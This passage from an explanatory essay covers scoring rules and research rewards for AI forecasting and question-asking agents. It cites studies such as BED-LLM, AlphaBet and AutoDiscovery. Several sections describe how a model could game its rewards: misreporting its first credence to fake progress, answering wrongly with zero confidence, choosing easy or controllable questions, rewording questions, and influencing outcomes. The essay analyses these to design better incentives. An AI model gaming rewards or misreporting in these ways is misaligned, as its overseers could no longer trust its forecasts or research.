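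Huang and colleagues calculated the expected gain itself and varied the score. In one experiment, a program learned a curve from 3 starting points and 25 more that it chose. One version chose points to reduce ordinary squared error, and the other to reduce a weighted error that counted mistakes more heavily where the curve was high. The table shows average losses over 25 runs, so lower is better.

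| How the program chose points | Ordinary squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| For ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
| For weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each version did best on the error it was designed to reduce. The program that chose points for the weighted error did worse on ordinary error than random choice, because it chose too few points in the low parts of the curve. On a house-price dataset, targeting a different loss from the one used for evaluation often made the result about ten times worse.

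Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit in classification, but they compared the log score with a weighted log score that counted two classes 50 times as much as the rest. Because that weight depends on the outcome, honest probabilities no longer earn the best expected score, as with the tripled penalty for disasters in an earlier example. The experiments support choosing data to suit the score that will be used to judge the forecasts, but they don't show how much a forecaster would lose by choosing data to suit the Brier score when the forecasts will be judged by the log score.

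### Uncertainty and value

A simpler strategy is to study whatever is most uncertain, without considering what an investigation might find. Suppose an agent must forecast two coin flips. It knows that the first coin is fair and that the second has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Its credence in heads is 0.5 for both.

Studying a thousand past flips of the fair coin would leave the agent's credence at 0.5, so this research is worth nothing under any scoring rule. One look at the second coin settles the question about it, which is valuable under all three. An agent that studies whatever is most uncertain has no reason to prefer the second coin. Once it has settled that question, it will spend the rest of its budget on the fair coin, because its credence there stays at 0.5.

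The active-learning loop avoids this problem. If both models in the news example gave an article a 50% chance of being about sport, neither label would change the models' weights, so labelling the article would have no value.

Picking questions by uncertainty also removes most of the scoring rule's influence. Hofman and colleagues point out that their measures of total uncertainty all rank yes/no questions in the same order, with those closest to even odds first. An agent that chose questions this way would therefore study the same yes/no questions under log, Brier and spherical scoring.

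Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty due to chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty due to ignorance *epistemic*. Measuring only epistemic uncertainty solves the problem of the fair coin, but it still doesn't measure how valuable a label would be. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that epistemic uncertainty concerns how much better a prediction about one particular input could be, while the best label to request is the one that most reduces error over all inputs. The models' predictions might differ widely for an article in a language that no other article uses, but less for a report on a football transfer, whose label could improve thousands of similar predictions. When Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods of measuring uncertainty, some that ranked near the top on one task ranked near the bottom on another.

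If an agent's ten forecasting questions are unrelated, each study helps with only one of them and this difference shrinks. But research isn't always worthwhile, even when the agent's uncertainty is entirely ignorance. If a court has already decided a case but sealed its ruling until next month, research is worth nothing unless a source the agent can reach offers some clue.

### Language models that ask questions

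Language models can generate questions as well as choose among them. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the game 20 Questions. In its method, a language model lists possible targets, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions, and a program calculates the information gain of each and asks the one with the highest gain.

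The program calculates a question's gain as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the target. In an illustrative example, the target is a famous man. "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which only 0.17 would remain for someone who knew who he was, so the gain is 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because few people know the answer even for a named celebrity. The gain is therefore only 0.01. As with the fair coin, the answer is very uncertain, but learning it would reveal almost nothing about the target.

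Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A second language model, given the target, answered the questions. The table gives the average success rate of the six models.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Prompting, with reasoning before each question | 44% | 41% | 34% |
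| Model picks from the proposed questions by its own judgment | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Most even split of the possible targets | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| Highest information gain (BED-LLM) | 86% | 74% | 52% |

The success rate on celebrities rose from 45% under ordinary prompting to 86% with BED-LLM for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 19% to 91% for Mistral-Large. The third row shows that the models often failed to recognise the best question even when they had proposed good ones.

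In a second task, a model asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations received somewhat higher ratings than those from ordinary prompting. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did not improve the ratings. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about a user's favourite ice cream, where the answer is hard to predict but gives no information about their taste in films.

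All six models date from 2024, so newer ones may gain less from the method. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) found that models with stronger reasoning gain more information per question, especially early in a game. Larger models generated better questions, and smaller ones partly compensated by considering more questions.

BED-LLM uses the log score throughout, and replacing it with Brier would probably stop the method from working. Under Brier, "Is he European?" would score the same as "Is he Elvis Presley?", as in the Person Game, unless the program planned ahead. Good results with information gain in this game are therefore weak evidence about which rule suits a one-off forecast.

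Other researchers train models to ask better questions by rewarding each useful step. *A²TGPO* (2026) bases a search agent's reward on how much each search raises the probability the agent gives to the correct answer, which is the change in its linear score. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a clarifying question by the rise in the logarithm of that probability, which is the change in log score. The linear score isn't proper, but an honest agent's expected linear score is the sum of its squared probabilities, the same as its expected Brier score. Before any rescaling during training, the first reward would therefore lead an agent with accurate probabilities to value searches as it would under the Brier score, and the second as it would under the log score.

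*A²TGPO* uses the probabilities of the agent in training, so the agent might raise its reward by becoming more confident. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* instead uses the probabilities of a separate model that training doesn't change. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) counts the pieces of information a question draws out. It also adds an estimate of where the conversation will lead, which addresses the weakness of looking only one step ahead. The methods have different tasks and training procedures, so comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

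### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

An agent calculates the value of research from its own probabilities, so errors in them can lead it to choose the wrong study. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models' raw beliefs about the target were heavily overconfident and often conflicted with earlier answers. When they used these beliefs without filtering them, average success fell from 71% to 27%, even though the formula for information gain was the same. Ordinary prompting, which doesn't use the formula, had a 30% success rate.

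The damage depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is yes 1% of the time, and an agent can settle one such question. The table shows how much the agent expects the answer to add to its score and how much it would actually add on average, both relative to the gain from settling an even-odds question.

| Agent's credence in yes | | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
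| 1% (correct) | Estimated and actual value | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| 0.1% (overconfident) | Estimated value | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| | Actual value | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| 5% (underconfident) | Estimated value | 0.286 | 0.190 | 0.166 |
| | Actual value | 0.116 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

The overconfident agent greatly underestimates the value of the answer under all three rules. The actual value hardly changes under Brier and spherical. Under log, overconfidence makes research on the question look less worthwhile even though its actual value rises, because the agent would now lose 6.9 points instead of 4.6 if the answer were yes.

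Whether this changes the agent's choice depends on how long the research takes. In an earlier example, a search could rule out a 1% possibility in 5% of the time needed to settle an even-odds question, so it was worth doing first if its relative value was above 0.05. Doing the search first is right under log but wrong under Brier and spherical. The overconfident agent postpones the search under all three rules, so it chooses wrongly only under log. The underconfident agent does the search first under all three, so it chooses wrongly under Brier and spherical.

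Random errors can also make a useless study look valuable. Suppose an agent estimates the value of a study by imagining each finding and asking a language model for a new probability. The study is irrelevant, so every answer should be 1%, but the answers vary between 0.5% and 1.5%. The formula counts this noise as learning. Under log, the study gets a value of 0.0013, about 26 times what the same amount of noise would produce around 50%. Under Brier, the error is the same size near 1% as near 50%, and under spherical it is about a third as large near 1%. An agent working for a log score could therefore waste time on near-certain questions because of noise.

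BED-LLM asks the model how likely each answer would be for each target, which is usually easier to answer than what it would believe after each imagined answer. A version that used those updated beliefs succeeded in only 42% of games. Noise may have contributed, but Choudhury and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of measuring uncertainty over a large and complicated set of possible targets.

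The most extreme error is to assign zero credence to something that can happen. Research on the question then looks worthless under every rule, and if the event occurs, the log score is minus infinity.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment is known to have given a language-model agent several questions, changed only the scoring rule, and recorded how the agent divided its searches or tokens (the short pieces of text that models process, a common measure of computing effort) among them. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) and *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) both study agents with limits on tokens and tool use, such as searches. But in both studies the agents spend each budget on a single question, and neither study varies a scoring rule.

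The simplest way to fill the gap would be to use the earlier sampling problem, where the best division of samples is known. An agent would divide 300 samples among three sources with frequencies of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, then make a forecast about each. It would see its scoring rule as an unnamed table of scores, so that it couldn't rely on what it had read about Brier or log scores. Nothing would be deducted from its score for taking samples, so the rules' different scales wouldn't matter.

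The best division of samples gives the even-odds source about 33% of them under log, 56% under Brier and 65% under spherical. If that share typically varied by 10 percentage points from one run to the next, about five runs per rule would usually be enough to distinguish log from Brier, but distinguishing Brier from spherical would take nearly 20.

A second stage would use real forecasting questions, some near even odds, some near certainty and some with many possible answers. Their outcomes would have to be more recent than the model's training data, and every agent would search the same fixed archive of documents. Each agent should state its initial credences before it learns the scoring rule, so that the rule can't affect them. Researchers could then count the searches and tokens the agent uses on each question, and score its final forecasts under all three rules.

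Experimenters would also need to distinguish bad choices from bad probabilities. They could measure the agent's calibration on a separate set of questions and use the result to correct its credences. If the agent's choices are sensible given its stated credences but poor given the corrected ones, it is responding properly to the rule but needs better probabilities. If its choices are poor given either set of credences, it isn't responding properly to the rule.

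The experiment should also compare agents that only read about a rule with agents that have trained under it. In Meder and Nelson's plankton experiments, people kept looking at the feature they had learned to use even after the payments changed. A language model trained under one rule might likewise keep choosing questions the same way when its prompt specifies another rule.

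## What AI research assistants are rewarded for studying

Developers already train language models with log and Brier scores, mostly to make the models' stated probabilities more accurate. Whether such training also affects what a model studies depends on how much the developer lets it decide. The developer may let an assistant divide its effort among a fixed list of questions, choose questions from a list, or write its own.

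If the assistant must answer every question on a fixed list, the curvature of the scoring rule affects how it divides its effort among them. If it can choose which questions to answer, it may prefer those it already knows the answer to, as forecasters may on platforms that rank by average score. A deadline also gives it a reason to choose questions that resolve soon.

An assistant that writes its own questions can also fit them to whatever evidence is easiest to get. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the reward is based on information gain. Each throw of a fair die earns ln 6 (about 1.79), more than twice the reward for settling an even-odds question. An assistant that could ask about its own die throws could keep earning rewards without studying anything else.

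### Proper scores as training rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small language model to give an answer together with its confidence q that the answer is right. The reward was

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is a Brier penalty. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the trained model's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) was 0.03. A model trained on correctness alone had an error of 0.37. Accuracy was similar, at 62% and 63%.

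The model was given its questions and paragraphs, so it could vary only how long it reasoned. But the formula shows what it would favour if it had more control over its research. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right has an expected reward of p². Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to that reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With a reward for correctness alone, both would add 0.1. The Brier term therefore gives a model with limited effort a reason to work on questions it can nearly answer and neglect the hard ones.

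*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) raises a similar concern about training forecasters on a Brier reward alone, because being right barely changes the score when confidence is low. Adding a separate reward for accuracy produced a more accurate model with an equally good Brier score, and the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards and lose accuracy mainly on harder questions.

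Damani and colleagues also show that the log score can't simply replace the Brier term. With the log score, a model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence. By this calculation, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward whenever the best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right, so the model is in effect rewarded for swapping a hard question for an easy one.

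*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the answer before training the confidence. For a stated confidence q, the reward is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, with a limit that keeps it finite. On trivia questions, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and accuracy stayed at 63%. The task involved no research, and the model reported confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, which is too coarse to separate 1% from 0.1%, a distinction the log score rewards heavily.

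### Training forecasters that search

Some newer systems let the model look for evidence. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model searches for information about future events, forecasts them, and receives a reward equal to the negative of its squared error once the outcomes are known. Its forecasts improved over eight days of training.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. On each date it could search a news archive that stopped at that date, read articles and run code. The reward was the Brier score of every forecast, with penalties for badly formatted output. On 230 later events, the model's average Brier score rose from 0.269 to 0.374 (higher is better), and the answer it rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

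To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model retrieved before and after training, then asked several models to forecast from each set without searching. Every model did better with the articles retrieved after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. But when both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 higher, so training improved the use of evidence about four times as much as the search.

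Training a model on evidence that someone else selected may even discourage it from doing research. Ye and colleagues also tested a version of GLM-4.5-Air trained with the earlier accuracy-plus-Brier method, which supplies the articles in advance. When given search tools, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

| Source | Reward | Research the model could vary |
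|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Correctness plus Brier | Length of reasoning |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Log, with a limit | None |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* | Correctness plus Brier | Length of reasoning |
| *FutureWorld* | Brier | Searches |
| Ye and colleagues | Brier on every date | Searches, reading and code |

In all five cases, the developers chose the questions. Even the systems that search provide little evidence of how a scoring rule affects the way a model divides effort among questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which describes the environment used for AlphaBet, limits tool calls separately for each forecast, to 200 or 400 in its own experiments, and AlphaBet's reward doesn't penalize tool calls. Because searching more on one question carries no penalty and doesn't reduce the searches available for others, the model should make every search that might help under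 any strictly proper rule.

Rewarding each forecast date separately also gives a model too little incentive to do research that helps with later forecasts. A version of AlphaBet that carried notes from one date to the next did slightly worse than the version without notes. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because they rewarded each date separately, so the model got no reward when a note improved a later forecast.

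The training procedure can also undo a proper rule's incentive to report honestly. In GRPO, a common method, a model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. GRPO normally divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the spread can change which report is best because the spread depends on the outcome.

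Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10% and the model's attempts cluster closely around it. The attempts' scores vary nine times as much if the answer is yes as if it is no. Dividing by the spread of the scores removes this difference, so the yes cases count for a ninth of what they should. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then pushes the model towards about 1%. The same happens under the log, Brier and spherical rules. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the division improved both log and Brier scores without a significant change in accuracy. The division would also cancel any extra weight on an important question, since multiplying a question's scores by ten multiplies their spread by ten.

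### Searching for surprise

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), writes its own questions. A user supplies a dataset, and a group of language-model agents propose hypotheses about it, write code to test them and interpret the results (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, *AutoDiscovery*, 2025). The system looks for *Bayesian surprise*, the distance between its beliefs before and after a test.

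To measure a belief, the system asks a language model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the test result and then with it. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the test and 3 times after. The system adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to the count, which makes its average belief before the test 25/32, or 78%. It then pools the two rounds, and the belief falls to 28/62, or 45%. In the original version, this counts as a surprise because the belief crossed 50%. If 9 of the later answers had been "true", the belief would have fallen only to 55% and the test would have earned no reward.

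The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one builds on the tests along its branch. The system favours branches that have produced many surprises per test, with a bonus for branches it has seldom visited. It uses past surprises as a guide to future ones instead of calculating the expected value of a test beforehand. With a budget of 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, this procedure found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods with the same reward.

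Agarwal and colleagues then asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field to rate hypotheses that the system had found under four rewards. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's own rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
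| Model's rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Searching for Bayesian surprise was good at finding hypotheses that surprised people, but those hypotheses were no more interesting or useful than the others.

The original reward resembles a score with all its weight at a decision threshold of one half. A test that lowered the system's belief in a drug's safety from 99% to 60% would earn no reward, although it might change many decisions. A February 2026 revision replaced this reward with the size of the change in average belief. If an agent's beliefs are consistent, the expected size of this change equals the test's value under a V-shaped scoring rule with its point at the prior, which is the kind of rule that best motivates a single study.

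Rewarding an AI for how much its beliefs move can go wrong over a series of studies. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares two such rewards with rewards based on log and Brier scores. In one example, the log and Brier rewards favour complete information, but the movement rewards can favour many small updates instead.

Suppose an agent has 50% credence in a claim. It can settle the question at once, which moves its credence by 0.5, or it can collect small findings, each equally likely to move its credence up or down by 0.25, until it reaches 0 or 1. Three small findings move its credence by an expected total of 0.625 but leave the question open half the time. Under the Brier score, the conclusive answer is worth 0.25 and the three findings are worth 0.156.

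AutoDiscovery scores each hypothesis only once, but its hypotheses overlap. It compares each result with what the language model believed before the run began, so it can earn a reward for a result that its earlier findings already implied. In the follow-up paper *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. The number of surprises fell by about 37%. Human experts who checked a smaller sample judged that earlier findings were relevant to 30% of the surprises in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

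Using the updated beliefs in the reward made almost no difference to how many real surprises the system found. It found 31% more after two changes to which hypotheses it considered. It skipped any hypothesis for which earlier findings had already moved its belief by more than 0.2, and it prioritized hypotheses unlike any it had tested. A better score may therefore achieve little if the assistant keeps proposing the same kinds of question.

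The search has led to at least one confirmed discovery. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that AutoDiscovery had found signs that immune activity in one type of breast cancer is stronger than doctors had recognised. Researchers confirmed the finding in data from other patients and in tumour samples. It is hard to know how common such successes are. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May.

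### False progress

An assistant rewarded for the improvement in its score can earn that reward without doing research, because it controls its first report. For example, an assistant that already has a credence of 0.9 could report 0.5, do no research and then report 0.9. It would expect its score to improve even though it had learned nothing. Rewarding improvement looks natural because the value of a study is itself an expected improvement in score.

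| Rule | Expected score of 0.5 | Expected score of 0.9 | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.693 | −0.325 | 0.37 |
| Brier | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.906 | 0.20 |

A first report of 0.1 would raise the gain to 1.76 under log, 0.64 under Brier and 0.71 under spherical. Under log the gain has no limit, because the assistant can make its first report as close to zero as it likes. If it can also choose its questions, it will prefer those it is already sure about, which least need research.

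One remedy is to score the first report too. Adding the first score to the improvement leaves just the final score, so lying at the start gains nothing. If the first score counts twice, the total is the sum of the two scores, and lying lowers the expected total. In the example, the honest assistant expects a Brier total of 1.82 and the dishonest one 1.66. AlphaBet's reward has this form, since it adds up the scores from every date. Scoring the first report doesn't change the incentive to do research between the reports.

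Another remedy is to measure progress from a benchmark that the assistant can't influence, such as a crowd's forecast or another model's. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which trains a model to persuade another model, measures the listener's belief before the persuader's first message. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search by how much more likely the right answer is given the retrieved documents than given random ones. But the model being trained calculates both likelihoods, so this benchmark isn't fully independent.

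Rewards for each step of research also need to count falls in belief in the correct answer as losses. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), an agent asks questions and is rewarded by the change in its own belief in the correct answer. If falls count as losses, the rewards add up to the last belief minus the first, so wavering in between gains nothing. If only rises counted, an assistant could alternate between 0.5 and 0.9 and be rewarded for each rise. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) keeps the negative rewards for a different reason, to discourage searches that confuse the model.

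The false-progress example is hypothetical. AutoDiscovery can't learn to produce false progress because its language model isn't trained on the reward for surprise, but a model trained directly on such a reward might learn to do so.

### Deadlines and wording

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that rewards based on real outcomes are sparse and delayed. If training ends in three months, research on a question that resolves in a year earns no reward, so an assistant that can choose its questions should avoid it. Training on past events solves this problem because the outcomes are already known. The developer should still include forecasts made long before the outcome. In AlphaBet, training on several dates per event instead of one improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

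For new questions, the user could ask an independent panel for a forecast three months later and score the assistant against that forecast instead of the outcome. If the panel says 80%, the assistant gets 80% of the score for yes plus 20% of the score for no. Under the Brier rule, a report of 70% would earn 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.83. The assistant maximizes its expected score by reporting the forecast it expects from the panel, which is its own credence if it thinks the panel is unbiased.

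An assistant that writes its own questions and is scored with the Brier or spherical rule has a reason to choose broad answer categories. For example, learning a card's suit raises its expected score more when the possible answers are the four suits than when they are the 52 cards. To remove this incentive, the user can fix the possible answers before the assistant plans its studies, or use the log score, which gives the same expected gain in both cases.

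The log score doesn't prevent duplicate questions, though. Ten questions about whether inflation will exceed 3.0%, 3.1% and so on may all depend on one report, and the assistant would collect a reward for each. AutoDiscovery merges duplicate hypotheses after each run, and human reviewers agreed with the merge in 91% of the pairs they checked. The user could also ask for one forecast over all the combinations of answers, so that the log score counts each piece of information only once.

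*Dr. Free* (2026) trains one model to write search questions for another. To avoid questions that are too easy, it rewards a question if the full set of intended evidence makes the answer more likely than any shortcut does. This discourages questions that a single passage could answer, but it doesn't ensure that the model's questions are worth asking.

### Outcomes the assistant can influence

A forecast can change the event it is about. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of people who hear a forecast of high inflation, buy goods early and so push prices up. In one of Chan's models, the event's probability moves a share α of the way from its original value p towards the forecast. If α is below one half, the report with the best expected Brier score is

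p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond them. Suppose p is 70% and α is one quarter. An honest report leaves the probability at 70% and has an expected score of 0.79. A report of 80% raises the probability to 72.5% and has an expected score of 0.795, the highest available. If α is 0.3, the best report is 85%.

Chan proves that in this model, no strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal for any original probability between 0 and 1 except one half. The same holds in a second model, where extreme forecasts make the event less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay home. In the second model, the best reports under the Brier and spherical rules are closer to the truth than those under the log rule, but in the first model no rule's best reports are consistently closest.

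Chan proposes paying a fixed amount regardless of the forecast and penalising misreporting that an audit uncovers, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A fixed payment also gives the forecaster no reason to do research, so it is a poor fit for a research assistant.

The user could instead keep some forecasts, chosen at random, sealed until the outcomes are known, and score only those. The assistant wouldn't know which forecasts were sealed, so it couldn't improve its score by using its forecasts to influence the outcomes. But it would be forecasting what happens when nobody reads its forecasts.

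Sealing forecasts does not stop an assistant from influencing events in other ways, such as emailing the people involved. An assistant earns as much by making an even-odds event certain as by researching it conclusively, so one that chooses its own questions has a reason to look for events it can control. The user has to rule out such influence separately, as with the bird sanctuary in Carr's example.

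### Four questions and 40 hours

Suppose a company that makes electric bicycles has four questions and 40 hours of an assistant's time. Each question has one possible study, which takes 20 hours and can't be shortened, so the assistant can do two. The questions are unrelated, the assistant's credences are accurate, and its total score is the sum of its scores on all four questions. The Brier score here is the version that sums over all possible answers to a question.

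| Question | Credence | What the study shows | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a rival cut its prices? | 50% yes | An answer that is right 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| Which of ten cities will buy the most bicycles? | 10% each | Whether it is one of the five on the coast | 0.693 | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| Will a new tariff cover the motors? | 10% yes | The answer | 0.325 | 0.180 | 0.094 |
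| Can the battery catch fire? | 2% yes | The answer | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.020 |

The assistant chooses a different pair of studies under each rule: the city and the tariff under log, the rival and the tariff under Brier, and the city and the rival under spherical. No rule leads it to study the battery.

What the company gains depends on its decisions:

- **Rival:** It can delay a launch at a cost of $30,000, or go ahead and lose $60,000 if the rival cuts its prices. The study saves $9,000 on average.
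- **City:** It has already signed a lease for its only showroom, so the study saves nothing.
- **Tariff:** It can stockpile motors for $15,000, or pay $50,000 if the tariff covers them. The study saves $3,500.
- **Battery:** It can redesign the battery for $100,000, or lose $2 million if there is a fault. At a risk of 2% it wouldn't pay for the redesign, and its expected loss is $40,000. The study cuts this to $2,000, a saving of $38,000.

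| Plan | Studies | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Log | City, tariff | $3,500 |
| Brier | Rival, tariff | $12,500 |
| Spherical | City, rival | $9,000 |
| Best for the company | Battery, rival | $47,000 |

Brier comes closest only because of the decisions in this example. If the company were still choosing where to open its showroom, the city study might be the most valuable of the four.

Weighting scores by importance helps more than changing the scoring rule. If the company multiplies the battery score by 5, the tariff score by 0.5 and the city score by 0.1, the assistant should study the battery and the rival under all three rules. The company has to know roughly what each decision is worth to set these weights.

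The company must also keep control of how the questions are worded. An assistant that could rewrite the city question might ask "Will it be a city on the coast?", which the same 20 hours of study would settle. The value of the study would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 under Brier and from 0.131 to 0.293 under spherical, and would stay at 0.693 under log. The assistant would then study the new question first under every rule, unless the company gave it the same low weight as the old one.
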